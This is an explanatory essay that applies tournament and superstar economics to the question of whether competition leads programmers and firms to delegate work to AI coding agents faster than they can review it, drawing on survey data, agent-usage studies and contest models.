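# How competition can push people and firms to delegate to AI agents faster than they can supervise them

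## The claim and what it would take to show it

AI agents are AI systems that carry out a task over many steps, using tools and taking actions, with little or no human input between steps. Companies and individuals now hand them a good deal of paid work, especially in programming. One worry is that competition will push people to hand over work faster than they can supervise it.

Suppose two programmers on the same team, Ruth and Daniel, are competing for one promotion. Each runs several coding agents at once, and their manager mostly sees how many tasks each of them finishes. While Ruth reads what her agents wrote, she starts no new tasks, and Daniel may well be starting some. She can finish more tasks by reading less, and Daniel can work this out too. If both read less, one of them still gets the promotion, as would have happened anyway, but the company is left with code from both that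 nobody has read. The same reasoning applies to software firms competing for market share.

The claim is plausible, but evidence that people are pressed to use AI does not show that they supervise it poorly. In May, Fortune (2026) reported, from interviews by the Financial Times, that an Amazon employee complained of "so much pressure" to use the company's AI tools. An employee under that pressure could still check every line the tools produce.

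### Agents and how people supervise them

There is no agreed definition of an agent. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, counts any AI system with tools that let it take actions. For supervision, the amount an agent does between human inputs matters most. *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), also by Anthropic, covers sessions with its programming agent, Claude Code, from October 2025 to April 2026. Each instruction from a user set off about ten actions on average and sometimes more than a hundred.

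Delegation means giving an agent a task to carry out while a person or firm remains responsible for it, as *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) describes. An employee whose agent breaks the payment system, for example, still has to answer for it. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), from Google DeepMind, uses the word more broadly, to include handing over authority and responsibility along with the task. That may suit networks of agents that pass work to one another, but the narrower definition fits an office better.

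Checking is the effort, human or automated, that goes into finding errors in what an agent did or is about to do. It takes several forms:

- Approving each action before the agent takes it, which is the default in Claude Code.
- Reviewing finished work. For programmers this often means reading a pull request, a proposed change to a shared body of code that others can review before anyone merges it.
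- Monitoring a run and interrupting when something looks wrong. The monitoring can be continuous or periodic, or an event can trigger it.
- Leaving the review to an automated checker, meaning an AI or other program that reviews the agent's actions or output in place of a person.

Supervision is hard to measure because people replace one form of it with another. Anthropic found that new users of Claude Code automatically approved every action in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience did so in over 40%. But the experienced users also interrupted the agent more often. Counting only approvals would suggest that oversight had fallen sharply, when at least part of the change was a shift from approving actions to monitoring them.

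JetBrains' *AI Coding Agents* (2026) reports that 90% of professional developers used coding agents at work at least weekly and 68% used them daily, based on a survey of more than 15,000 developers between May and July 2026. JetBrains sells programming tools, including agents. EconoTimes' *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests* (2026) reports that more than 40% of the pull requests opened in September 2026 on GitHub, the largest site for sharing code, began as an agent's draft, up from 17% in March. The GitHub figure does not show how many of those drafts anyone read carefully.

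Most other workers use AI much less. *AI and Time at Work* (Lazer, Uslu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 38,375 American adults in the summer of 2026, found that 55% of workers did not use any kind of AI for their work even once a month. The best evidence on delegation therefore comes from programming, where, unusually, tests can catch many errors automatically and version histories make many mistakes reversible. The findings may not apply to other occupations, such as law.

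### Two meanings of "faster than they can supervise"

Suppose Ruth needs ten minutes to set an agent a task and fifty minutes to read the result properly. In an eight-hour day she can set and read eight tasks. If her manager expects twenty, the reading alone would take more than sixteen hours, so she cannot check them all properly however conscientious she is. Twenty tasks a day exceed her supervision capacity, the amount of agent work a person or team can check to a given standard in a given time. Tomašev and colleagues compare this limit to a manager's span of control, the number of subordinates one person can manage effectively.

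Daniel, by contrast, has enough time to supervise the work he was given but chooses to check it less than it warrants. His six tasks take an hour to delegate, and reading the results would take five, so he could finish with two hours to spare. Instead, he reads for one hour and spends the rest of the day starting extra tasks.

By evening, Ruth's and Daniel's situations look alike. An observer who arrived then would see that Daniel had hit the limits of human attention, but not that he hit them only because he chose to start 42 tasks, far more than anyone could read in a day. Better reviewing tools would help to tell the cases apart. If the time needed to read a result fell by half, Ruth would read more of her twenty, while Daniel might well use the saved time to start more tasks.

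Over-delegation is delegating with less checking than someone who bore all the consequences of errors would choose. By this standard, plenty of unread code is fine. A script that runs once and changes nothing important may need almost no checking. But suppose a more important change takes half an hour to read, and one reading in twenty catches a bug that would have taken forty hours to fix. Reading then saves two hours on average, so someone who bore all the consequences would read the change. If only four of those forty hours would fall on Daniel, reading takes him thirty minutes and saves him twelve on average. He skips it and so over-delegates, even without a rival.

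### The chain of links

The claim about competition needs several things to be true together:

1. Rewards depend on rank.
2. AI makes those rewards steeper, or makes speed cheaper to buy.
3. Checking costs speed.
4. Errors surface late, or fall on someone else.
5. So people check less than they would if they bore all the costs.

Economists call a contest a tournament when rewards depend on rank among rivals rather than on absolute performance. The prize gap is the difference in reward between a higher and a lower rank. Ruth is in a tournament if her prospects get worse when Daniel produces more and she produces the same as before. If the company promotes everyone who meets a fixed standard, she is not in a tournament, however hard she works.

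Much of what newspapers report as AI competition leaves it unclear whether people are competing. Fortune reported that a Meta employee built a leaderboard ranking the company's roughly 85,000 workers by how many tokens (the chunks of text that a model reads and writes) they consumed. It is less clear whether a high rank brought any benefit, and using tokens is different from finishing work. Amazon said that it would not use its usage statistics in performance evaluations, but one employee quoted by HCAMag said that managers looked at them anyway and that "some people are very competitive about it." A Microsoft engineer who talked to The Pragmatic Engineer, the newsletter that publishes *The Pulse*, was inflating their AI use to avoid being seen using too little. That sounds like fear of falling below a minimum level of use, which people can have without competing to use the most.

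If AI has made rewards steeper, prize gaps should have widened more in occupations that adopted agents than in those that did not. If agents help the weakest workers most and pay gaps shrink, this part of the claim is wrong. Competition could still push people to check less, though, if agents let them produce more in the time saved. Someone who skipped an hour of checking used to gain an hour of typing, but can now use that hour to launch half a dozen tasks. Testing this requires measuring how much extra measured output (the part of performance that the ranking records) a person gains by giving up an hour of checking, and whether agents have increased that gain.

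It seems obvious that checking slows work over a day, but it is less obvious over a quarter, since a bug that Ruth catches on Tuesday is easier to fix than the same bug under three months of later code. If careful checkers finish more in the long run, and the manager judges them over the long run, then competition favours care and the argument fails. A good, cheap automated checker would have much the same effect. Whether checking slows work in the long run probably depends on the type of work. Tomašev and colleagues put mathematical proofs and formally verified code among the tasks whose results are easy to validate, and open-ended research among those that need expensive, labour-intensive oversight.

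Whether competition weakens supervision depends largely on when errors surface and who bears the consequences. Competition can reward care as easily as speed. If Daniel's bugs were traced to him before the promotion decision, a bigger prize would make him read more. Testing the claim therefore requires defect records that show when each error was found, who approved the work and who repaired it. Finding that most errors return to their makers within days would undermine the claim, while finding that they surface after the promotion and are left to a colleague would support it.

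Light checking alone does not show that people check too little. Researchers would also need to show that more checking would have been worthwhile and that competition prevented it. To test the first, they could give a careful reviewer a sample of unread changes and ask whether the errors found would have done more damage than the reviewer's time was worth. The cleanest test of the second is an experiment that gives everyone the same tasks and agents, but randomly pays some people by rank and others a flat rate for correct work. If both groups check equally, competition is not making people careless in that setting, even if the evidence for every earlier step looks strong. Outside the laboratory, researchers could compare how much people check when they are close to a promotion with how much similar people check when they have none in prospect.

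### Other reasons for light checking

Daniel may be right to trust his agents. Anthropic reported that between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on its staff's hardest tasks doubled, while human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. Checking less is sensible when the work gets better. If trust explains light checking, we would expect people to check less where agents have a good record and to resume checking when the task is new or the stakes are high, whatever their colleagues are doing. The Anthropic figures fit that account, but they don't show whether an intervention would have caught the remaining failures.

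Habit and fatigue are another possible explanation. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that Claude Code users accept 93% of the permission requests they see, and warns that people gradually stop paying close attention to what they approve. The acceptance rate alone isn't enough to show fatigue, because 93% of the requests may be sensible. Better evidence would be that checking gets worse as the day goes on or as requests pile up, including among people who work alone.

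Employees may also delegate more because their employer tells them to. Fortune (2026) reported in February that Accenture now considers AI use in promotions and KPMG assesses it in annual reviews. An employee who delegates more because of such a policy is following instructions, and the policy can work without any colleague losing out. If the instructions are the cause, delegation should increase after the policy is introduced, and by as much among people who have no chance of promotion. Even then, the policy might increase AI use without changing how much people check the work.

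The alternative explanation that is hardest to rule out is that people delegate to save time and effort, because it predicts nearly the same behaviour as competition. Daniel did this when he compared his twelve minutes with his thirty. Huang and colleagues model a single worker who weighs the value of success against the effort of doing and checking the work. The worker has no competitors or psychological biases but can still delegate too much, because the employer's losses from a failure differ from the worker's. A company could therefore abolish every ranking and bonus and still have as much unread code as before.

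For the claim to hold, competition itself must reduce supervision, which the same invented example can illustrate. Suppose Daniel bears fifteen of the forty hours instead of four. Reading now takes him thirty minutes and saves him forty-five, so without a rival he reads. Now suppose he has a rival for a promotion, and using the half hour to finish another task would improve his chances by an amount he values at a full hour. He stops reading. Only that change is due to competition, and a study that compares rushed workers with ideal ones cannot isolate it without varying the rivalry.

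The explanations also overlap. A board may order staff to use more AI because it fears a rival firm, in which case competition is still the cause, but between firms rather than workers. A worker who runs too many agents because a colleague does will also be tired, so finding fatigue among reviewers does not rule out competition, which may be why they had forty changes to read.

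## How contests reward speed, risk and hidden shortcuts

The standard model of a contest like Ruth and Daniel's comes from Lazear and Rosen's *Rank-Order Tournaments as Optimum Labor Contracts* (1981). One puzzle they tried to explain was why a vice-president's salary might triple on the day he becomes president, even though his skills haven't. They argued that the president's salary is a prize that gives everyone below him a reason to work.

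### How hard two rivals compete

In Lazear and Rosen's model, each of two workers produces output q = μ + ε, where μ is the expected output she chooses and ε is luck. Her cost, C(μ), rises faster as μ increases. The worker who produces more gets W₁ and the other gets W₂, however small the difference in output. Lazear and Rosen had a whole career in mind, but the same math applies equally well to a quarter's tasks.

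Ruth wins if her planned lead over Daniel is bigger than whatever advantage luck gives him. If G is the cumulative distribution of that advantage (his luck minus hers), her chance of winning is G(μ_Ruth − μ_Daniel), and her expected payoff is

W₂ + (W₁ − W₂) × G(μ_Ruth − μ_Daniel) − C(μ_Ruth).

One more unit of output raises her chance of winning by g(μ_Ruth − μ_Daniel), where g is the density of the same distribution. She adds output until the gain from one more unit equals its cost. Daniel has the same costs and does the same sum, so they plan the same output, the difference between them is zero, and both end up where

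C′(μ) = (W₁ − W₂) × g(0).

The left side is the marginal cost of effort, or the burden on the worker of producing the last unit of output. W₁ − W₂ is the prize gap, which stays the same if both salaries rise by the same amount, although such a raise may affect who enters the contest. The last term, g(0), is the density at zero of the difference in the two workers' luck. It measures how much one extra unit of output raises a worker's chance of winning when the two are level. If each worker's luck follows a normal curve with standard deviation σ, g(0) is 1/(2σ√π), so a noisier contest gives a weaker reason to work.

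Say the promotion is worth $20,000 and luck has a standard deviation of five tasks. Then g(0) is about 0.056, so one extra task raises Ruth's chance of promotion by about 5.6 percentage points, which is worth about $1,130 to her. She keeps going until the effort of another task outweighs that gain. With a standard deviation of ten tasks, an extra task is worth only about $560 to her, so she stops sooner. Either way, she and Daniel each win half the time.

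Lazear and Rosen proved that this need not be wasteful. A firm that sets too large a gap pushes its staff past the point where extra output is worth the effort, and a competing firm can hire them away by offering a smaller gap. If a task is worth $500 to the firm, the right gap in this example is about $8,900, which produces the same effort as paying $500 per task. A well-chosen bonus for beating a fixed standard works too. So ranking people does not by itself make them work too much or badly. But the proof assumes that the firm cares only about output and that competition for staff limits the gap. Large gaps can also arise without any employer choosing them, as in Rosen's model of superstars from the same year.

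Many economists prefer the Tullock contest, named after Gordon Tullock, which defines the chance of winning directly as a share of effort. If Ruth spends R and Daniel spends D, her chance is Rᵏ / (Rᵏ + Dᵏ). The exponent k plays the same role as g(0) in Lazear and Rosen's model, so a higher k means effort matters more relative to luck. In equilibrium each of them spends k/4 of the prize, which is $5,000 each for a $20,000 prize when k = 1. With ten contestants, each spends only $1,800, but together they spend $18,000. However, Ryvkin and Drugov show in *The shape of luck and competition in winner-take-all tournaments* that total effort can fall as rivals join if extreme luck is common enough.

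In a rat race, all rivals put in more effort or take more risk to keep their relative position, and all end up worse off. George Akerlof's 1976 version doesn't need a fixed prize. Workers on an assembly line share what the line produces, and employers cannot tell who is more able. Abler workers can bear a fast line more easily, so they choose one faster than they would like to avoid sharing with slower colleagues. Those colleagues do the same to avoid people who are slower still, and everyone except the slowest works too fast.

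Something similar could happen with agents. Ruth might prefer to run four at a time, but if weaker colleagues also run four and her manager takes the number as a sign of ability, she may run seven to stand out. Competition between employers won't easily fix this, because a firm that offered a slower pace would mostly attract weaker workers.

### Work that the ranking leaves out

Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom showed in 1991 that strong rewards for a measured task draw effort away from an unmeasured one if the two compete for the same worker's time and attention. Daniel, for instance, takes some pride in his code and values his first hour of reading each day at $60, the second at $40, the third at $20 and a fourth at nothing. On a flat salary, with nothing better to do, he reads for three hours. If his employer pays a bonus that makes an hour of launching tasks worth $30 to him, he gives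 up the third hour of reading. If the bonus makes that hour worth $50, he gives up the second as well.

Paying Daniel per task does as much damage as a promotion would, even without a rival. A contest makes the problem worse when it raises the reward for the measured task. The $1,130 that Ruth could gain from one more task works like a bonus of $1,130 per task, which would leave very little pride in readable code. The pay gap that Lazear and Rosen would recommend is therefore too large if the company also needs people to read code. For such jobs, Holmström and Milgrom advise weakening the reward for the measured part, in some cases by paying a flat salary.

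### Why a single prize favours risk

Lazear and Rosen mention in a footnote that the workers in their model cannot choose how much luck affects their output. But programmers who use agents can make their results more variable by not reading the agents' code, because unread code usually works but occasionally fails badly.

Hvide (2002), in *Tournament Rewards and Risk Taking*, models workers who choose both their average output and its spread. The only equilibrium has too much risk and too little effort. In the formula, if Ruth and Daniel both take enough risk to double σ, g(0) halves. An extra task is then worth $560 instead of $1,130, so both can work less without either falling behind the other. As a remedy, Hvide proposes giving the top prize to whoever produces the most moderate output.

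Overconfidence may weaken the incentive to take risks in contests. In *Risk taking and effort provision in tournaments with overconfident players* (2025), each player wrongly thinks she is the favourite. A favourite prefers to leave less to chance, so overconfident players can take less risk than rational ones.

With more rivals, people may take risks that lower their average output. Suppose ten programmers compete, and a random draw breaks any ties. Each can do safe work, which scores 100, or unchecked work, which scores 130 with probability 0.6 and 40 otherwise. Unchecked work averages 94, so it is worse for the company.

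| One programmer's choice | If the other nine work safely | If the other nine skip the checks |
|---|---|---|
| Safe work, chance of coming first | 10% | 0.03% |
| Unchecked work, chance of coming first | 60% | 10% |
| Safe work, chance of coming last | 10% | 1% |
| Unchecked work, chance of coming last | 40% | 10% |

A winner-take-all contest is a tournament in which one or a few top ranks receive nearly all the reward. Suppose ten people compete and only first place is rewarded. If one of them stops checking her work while the others continue, her chance of winning rises from 0.1 to 0.6. The others can see this too, and skipping the checks improves each person's odds whatever the rest do. In the resulting rat race, all ten stop checking, so each again has a 0.1 chance of winning, but average output has fallen from 100 to 94.

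Now suppose that first place earns nothing special and the company punishes whoever comes last. A lone risk-taker raises her chance of punishment from 0.1 to 0.4. Safe work is now the better choice whatever the others do, so all ten check their work. Only the prizes and penalties have changed, while the people, the agents and the intensity of the rivalry are the same. *Risk Taking in Contests and the Role of Carrots and Sticks* (Gilpatric, 2009) reaches the same conclusion in a general model, where adding a penalty for last place to a prize for first lets an organiser set the incentives to work and to gamble separately.

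If the company gives equal prizes to the top three, a lone risk-taker still benefits, because gambling raises her chance of a prize from 30% to 60%. With seven prizes, gambling would lower her chance from 70% to 60%, so she plays safe. *Modifying Variability and Correlations in Winner-Take-All Contests* puts the general dividing line at one half, with risk the better strategy when fewer than half the contestants win and caution better when more than half do. In this example the line is at 60% because the gamble succeeds 60% of the time. *Lowering the bar and limiting the field* (2020) adds that low standards, by making gambles less attractive, can also help an organiser pick the ablest people. A company that promotes nearly everyone competent may learn more about its staff than one that promotes a single star.

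A single big prize can still be the right choice in some settings. When all ten programmers gamble, the best score is almost certain to be 130, so an organiser who needs one brilliant entry and can discard the rest should want them to gamble, though a company that ships everybody's code should not. Kim, Krishna and Ryvkin (2025), in *Choosing Your Own Luck*, find that paying only the winner brings out the most effort for a wide range of cost functions, even when contestants choose their own risk. That is a serious argument for winner-take-all pay, but the extra effort does little good if people put it into launching tasks whose output nobody reads.

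Other designs can also draw out effort. Moldovanu, Sela and Shi (2012), in *Carrots and Sticks*, show that punishing the bottom works better than rewarding the top for some distributions of ability. Ely, Georgiadis and Rayo (2026), in *Prizes and Feedback in Dynamic Contests*, study people who work towards an uncertain success, such as a law firm associate trying to win a client. The contest that draws the most effort from them resembles a raffle in which people who succeed early get more tickets, but those who succeed late still have a chance of winning.

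### Shortcuts that surface after the prize

In the ten-rival example, a failed gamble scores 40 because the score includes the damage. In practice, bugs often take longer to appear. If they surface after the promotion decision, unchecked work scores 130 every time. A penalty for last place then pushes people towards unchecked work as strongly as a prize for first does, because the penalty encourages care only if careless work can put them last.

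Economists study this problem as cheating. Their definition is often broad enough to include skipping a review, even if that breaks no rule. *Why Zero Tolerance Of Misconduct Is Undesirable In Contests*, for example, counts any action against the organiser's interest as misconduct. In *Cheating in contests* (Gilpatric, 2011), two rivals each choose how hard to work and how much to cheat, knowing they may be audited.

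Suppose Ruth and Daniel are competing for a promotion, and Daniel can finish five more tasks in the quarter by skipping his reading. If each person's output varies by luck, with a standard deviation of five tasks, skipping raises his chance of beating an honest Ruth from 50% to 76%. The company audits him with probability a before deciding, and if it does, he loses the promotion. Skipping therefore improves his chance of promotion as long as 0.76 × (1 − a) is more than 0.5, which means an audit rate below about 34%. The prize gap doesn't affect this threshold, because the promotion is all he stands to lose.

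Adding a fine lets the company deter him with fewer audits. If the fine is $20,000, auditing 15% of the time is enough. If the promotion's value then doubles to $40,000 and the fine stays the same, the company has to audit 21% of the time. A wider prize gap therefore does encourage shortcuts if the penalty stays fixed.

The company can also deter skipping with fewer audits if it audits both of them together. If there is no fine and Ruth is skipping her reading too, separate audits give Daniel an extra way to win, because the auditors might catch her and miss him. They have to audit about 29% of the time to make him prefer reading. If they always audit both or neither, he can't win that way, and 21% is enough. *Cheating and enforcement in asymmetric rank-order tournaments* likewise finds that joint audits deter cheating better than independent ones. It also finds that the front-runner has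 more reason to cheat when audits are rare, and the person behind has more reason when they are common. Choosing whom to audit by their starting position or final rank deters everyone more efficiently than auditing all of them at the same rate.

Stricter enforcement can backfire. *Why Zero Tolerance Of Misconduct Is Undesirable In Contests* shows that tolerating no misconduct may not minimize it. *Cheating in contests* (2016) models doping in sport and finds that tighter regulation may increase doping when drugs are a substitute for honest effort, and may also reduce honest effort. Reading agents' code and launching new tasks are similar substitutes because they compete for the same hours. If a manager starts auditing code, people may not respond by reading more of it.

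### A model in which steeper prizes help

*On Benchmark Hacking in ML Contests* (Qiu, Yu and Xu, 2026) adds AI to a contest model and concludes that steeper prizes can make people cut fewer corners, contrary to the simple claim that bigger prizes for the top make people cut more.

Their contestants split their time between two kinds of effort. Creative effort draws on ability and produces what the organiser wants. Mechanistic effort raises the score through standard tools and trial and error. For a programmer, designing a new architecture or working out what a vague client needs is creative, while writing boilerplate or translating code from one language to another is mechanistic. A contestant's average score is

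ν(a, θ) + ξ(b; γ),

where a is creative effort, b is mechanistic effort, θ is the contestant's ability and γ is the capability of AI. More ability makes creative effort more productive. Better AI makes mechanistic effort more productive, and by the same amount for everyone. Contestants earn a prize for their rank and some benefit from the score itself, such as reputation, and they pay for their total effort. The organiser sees only the score.

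While AI is weak, abler people find it easier to reach a high score, so they score higher and the ranking identifies them. At intermediate levels of AI, the weaker contestants bunch together, but the stronger ones still stand out. Beyond some level, mechanistic effort becomes so effective that even the ablest give up creative effort. Any given score is then equally hard for everyone to reach, so they all aim for the same one, and the winner is decided by luck rather than ability.

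In one of the paper's examples, a contestant's score is θa + γb, where θ is ability (between 0 and 3), a is effort that draws on ability, and b is mechanistic effort. Contestants put all their effort into whichever kind has the larger multiplier. If abilities are evenly spread, a third of contestants work mechanistically when γ is 1, two-thirds when γ is 2, and all of them when γ is above 3. Qiu and colleagues think that employers who have dropped take-home coding tests are right to worry about routine ones, but that asking candidates to diagnose an unfamiliar system would still reveal ability. They add that AI could delay the collapse by teaching people, or hasten it by letting their skills decay.

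The paper defines manipulation as putting in more mechanistic effort, but no more creative effort, than one would without rivals. This definition is useful here because it counts only the change that competition causes. The least able contestants manipulate, the most able do not, and what those in the middle do depends on how quickly the returns to each kind of effort fall.

Prizes are steeper, in the paper's sense, when every prize gap between neighbouring ranks is at least as large as before. Steeper prizes make contestants aim for higher scores. Mechanistic effort usually has diminishing returns, so a contestant aiming higher eventually runs out of easy improvements and has to do creative work. Some contestants who would do no creative work under flat prizes therefore do some under steep ones. Qiu and colleagues recommend sharply skewed rewards for this reason.

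The argument depends on those diminishing returns. The θa + γb case has none, so the dividing line stays at γ with or without a contest. Steeper prizes then don't get anyone to switch, and the people below the line just do more mechanistic work. Agents could move real jobs closer to that case, because someone with a long list of tasks can always start another agent, while someone tuning a model by hand soon runs out of ideas worth trying.

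Qiu and colleagues tested parts of the model on nearly 1,500 code scripts that contestants had shared on Kaggle, a website that hosts machine learning contests. They used an AI model, GPT-4.1-mini, to label the techniques in each script as creative or mechanistic. A stronger model, GPT-4.1, rechecked the techniques labelled creative and gave the same label only 63% of the time. Where the labels differed, the researchers used GPT-4.1's. On average, contestants used about 13 mechanistic techniques and fewer than one creative technique. Within the same contest, experts used 0.41 more creative techniques than non-experts, or nearly 50% more, and about the same number of mechanistic ones. Each creative technique was associated with a score 0.86 percentage points higher, compared with 0.05 for each mechanistic one, and experts appeared to gain more from creative techniques than non-experts did.

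These results fit the idea that ability helps mainly through creative work. They don't show whether rivalry causes manipulation, because every script comes from a contest. They also don't show the effect of AI, because the 28 contests ran between 2010 and 2021, before ChatGPT was released in late 2022, and contestants had nothing like today's agents.

The scripts don't test the result about prizes either. Another version of the paper tries to by comparing Kaggle contests that had three or fewer prizes with contests that had more. It treats a contestant's steadily rising scores as a sign of creative effort, and finds more of it in the contests with fewer prizes. But the case for steep prizes is still mostly theoretical, because those contests may differ from the others in many ways, and scores can also rise steadily when someone keeps adjusting the settings.

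This result is still a problem for the simple claim. Creative effort raises the score, so paying more for a higher score encourages more creative effort. Higher pay could also encourage more checking, if bugs come to light before the promotion decision. Qiu and colleagues do not model how carefully people choose to check, and it isn't obvious where checking would fit in their scheme. They class writing routine tests and verifying legal citations as mechanistic effort, which does not benefit the organiser in their model.

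## Whether AI makes rewards more concentrated at the top

Sherwin Rosen's *The Economics of Superstars* (1981) describes a superstar effect, in which small differences in talent or output become large differences in income. If AI strengthens this effect, people like Ruth and Daniel have more to gain from pulling ahead, and they give up more when they spend an hour reading code.

### Why income can rise faster than talent

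Rosen's explanation has two parts. Customers find lesser talent a poor substitute for greater talent. For example, hiring two mediocre tax lawyers doesn't get them the work of a good one. And one seller can serve many customers at little extra cost, as a singer can by selling recordings but not by performing in a small hall.

In a simple version of the model, customers pay a price p = vq, where q is the seller's talent and v is the price per unit of talent. The seller chooses how many customers, m, to serve at a cost of C(m), and earns vqm − C(m). A small increase in talent raises the price all m customers pay, so it is worth v × m per unit to her. Higher prices also make it worthwhile to serve more customers, so m rises with talent, and each further unit of talent is worth more than the last.

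How much more she earns depends on how easily she can expand. Let ε be the percentage increase in the customers she takes on when her price rises by 1%. If ε is constant, her income is proportional to q raised to the power 1 + ε. Someone 10% more talented than a rival then earns 10% more if neither can expand (ε = 0), 21% more if ε is 1, and 77% more if ε is 5.

Perri (2012) criticizes Rosen's theory in *A Competitive Model of (Super)Stars*, arguing that small differences in quality may not produce large differences in earnings, and that a few sellers can dominate markets that don't meet Rosen's conditions. A lopsided distribution of income is therefore not enough to show that Rosen's mechanism produced it.

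Rosen's sellers also aren't in a tournament, since customers pay for quality and not for rank. Robert Frank and Philip Cook added rank in their 1995 book on winner-take-all markets. The Kirkus review of the book, *The Winner-Take-All Society*, gives the example of the gymnast Mary Lou Retton, who won Olympic gold by a slim margin. Frank and Cook (2013) conclude in *Winner-Take-All Markets* that much of the rivalry for top prizes is costly and unproductive. That conclusion is about competition for rank. If Ruth and Daniel were freelancers with more clients than they could serve, Daniel could double his output without making Ruth worse off.

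### How agents could lift the limit on one person's output

A programmer who types her own code is close to the case where ε is zero, because her hours are limited. Agents could change that by letting her run a dozen tasks at once, but only if checking their work doesn't use up the hours she saves.

Ruth needs ten minutes to set a task for an agent and fifty to read the result, so she finishes eight a day. Suppose a more expert colleague, Miriam, can read a result properly in twenty minutes. She finishes sixteen, and if each is worth 10% more than Ruth's, her day's work is worth 2.2 times as much. With agents, a modest difference in skill has become a large difference in the value of their work. In this example, though, Miriam keeps her advantage only as long as careless work doesn't count. If Ruth stops reading the results, she can start 48 tasks a day, and a manager who counts finished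 tasks will rank her far above Miriam.

Some people already run agents on this scale. Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026), in *The Shift to Agentic AI*, studied the use of Codex, OpenAI's agent for coding and office work. On 11 June 2026, the median OpenAI employee had agents running for 2.5 hours. Employees at the 99th percentile ran about 71 agent-hours a day, the equivalent of three agents working around the clock. Over a week, 28.6% of users at OpenAI ran five or more agents at once, while roughly two-thirds of outside users never ran two at once.

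The gap between 2.5 and 71 hours measures how long agents ran, and an agent can run all night without producing anything useful, so the gap may not be the beginning of a superstar distribution, even though it looks like one. Johnston and colleagues also found that running time grew proportionally faster among lighter users, so the heaviest users may just have started earlier. OpenAI is also an unusual workplace because its staff can use unlimited AI.

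Extra capacity may concentrate a market more when the work is more interchangeable. *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* (2025) simulates a labour market whose workers are all AI agents. The market became more concentrated when each worker could hold eight jobs at once instead of one, but the increase was much smaller when tasks were diverse enough for workers to specialise. The simulated workers acted at random, so the result tests the mechanism but doesn't predict what will happen to programmers.

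### Early AI assistants helped weaker workers most

The first experiments with AI at work mostly found that it narrowed performance gaps between workers. *Agentic Delegation and the Language Frontier of Software Developers* (2026) reports that an AI assistant for customer support staff, studied by Brynjolfsson and colleagues, raised productivity by 14–15% on average and by 34% for novices. The assistant's developers had trained it on the conversations of successful staff, so it passed their methods on to beginners. Noy and Zhang found that ChatGPT helped less able writers most.

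Studies of programmers found a similar pattern. In *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues, 2023), developers with GitHub Copilot, which suggested code as they typed, built a simple web server 55.8% faster than those without it, and less experienced developers gained more. A later trial covered 4,867 developers at Microsoft, Accenture and a third large company. According to *One Developer Is All You Need* (2026), average output rose by 26%, with the gains mostly among juniors. MIT Sloan puts the gain for senior developers at 8% to 13%, and notes that the researchers couldn't judge the code's quality because they couldn't see it.

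New programmers also used AI more. Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues (2025), in *Who is using AI to code?*, trained a classifier to spot AI-written Python code on GitHub. In the United States in 2024, AI wrote 41% of the code from people who had just joined the site and 28% of the code from its most experienced users. Other things equal, this would narrow differences in productivity. But Daniotti and colleagues left the effect on elite programmers, where a superstar effect would show up first, to future research.

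If these results carried over to agents, they would be strong evidence against the premise. AI that improves weaker workers' performance makes them better substitutes for stronger ones, which removes one of Rosen's two conditions. But the tools in these studies completed a line of code or answered a question, and a person decided what to do with each suggestion.

There is some reason to expect agents to differ, because an agent that works alone for an hour leaves its user with a lot to judge. *Verified, not generated* (2026) reports that AI narrowed gaps where it supplied expertise that weaker users lacked or was reliably good at the task, but widened gaps or did harm where users had to judge its output for themselves. On a task beyond the model's ability, for example, consultants with AI were less likely to reach the right answer than consultants without it.

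*Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy* (Ide and Talamàs, 2023, revised 2025) models firms in which less knowledgeable people do routine work and pass hard problems up to more knowledgeable ones. AI that can only give advice helps the people at the bottom most, because it solves their hard problems without competing for their work. AI that can do the routine work by itself mainly benefits the people at the top, who can apply their knowledge to the output of many cheap workers. The least knowledgeable end up worse off if this AI knows only as much as the people who did the routine work. If it knows as much as the problem-solvers, both the bottom and the top gain, while the weaker problem-solvers move down into routine work. So in this model, better agents don't necessarily keep widening the gap between top and bottom.

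Hidalgo-Pérez (2026), in *The AI-Driven Skill Premium*, builds a model around the cost of checking. Once AI is mature, its net effect on a worker's productivity is proportional to

0.8 − σ / (h + 0.08),

where h is the worker's expertise and σ is how hard the AI is to supervise. With σ at 0.5, a senior worker with h = 0.70 comes out ahead (+0.16), while a junior with h = 0.15 would do better without AI (−1.37), because validating its output costs more than the output is worth. The break-even point is about 0.545. Hidalgo-Pérez argues that chatbots were easy to supervise, which is why they helped beginners, and that agents are harder because so much of their work is out of sight. In his simulation, the wage ratio between well-placed experts and vulnerable workers rises from 1.33 to 2.12 in ten years.

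That result depends on the assumption about supervision. If σ were half as large, the break-even point would fall to about 0.23, and many juniors would gain too. The paper's subtitle refers to "positional scarcity", but Hidalgo-Pérez uses "positional capital" to mean the time, savings and job security that let a worker retrain, not a rank in a contest. His model describes a widening gap between two broad groups, and is of little use for judging whether one or two people at the top would take all the rewards.

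### What studies of agents find

RDEL's *What skills become most valuable when developers work with AI agents?* describes a study by Suproteem Sarkar of companies using Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent. After the agent became the default, weekly code merges rose by 39% compared with organisations that lacked access, and companies didn't reverse significantly more of those changes in the next six months. Developers with 6.6 more years of experience accepted the agent's code 6% more often, whereas less experienced developers had accepted more code from autocomplete. LeadDev adds that experienced developers were more likely to ask the agent for a plan or an explanation, so perhaps they accept more because they get better code, but they may also be less inclined to read it. Acceptance rates alone don't distinguish between these explanations, and they don't measure pay.

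In Anthropic's study of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, an AI model read each transcript and rated how expert the user seemed at that particular task. Novices reached verified success, which requires hard evidence such as passing tests, in 15% of sessions, while users at intermediate level and above reached it in 28–33%. When a session ran into trouble, novices gave up without any code 19% of the time, compared with 5–7% for everyone else.

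The flat part of the curve matters most for Rosen's mechanism, because a master can't charge much more than a competent person if customers get nearly the same result from both. Occupation made little difference either. In sessions that produced code, each of the ten largest occupational groups came within seven percentage points of software workers, and managers were slightly ahead of them. That suggests a larger pool of possible rivals, which is hard to reconcile with rewards becoming more concentrated among a few stars.

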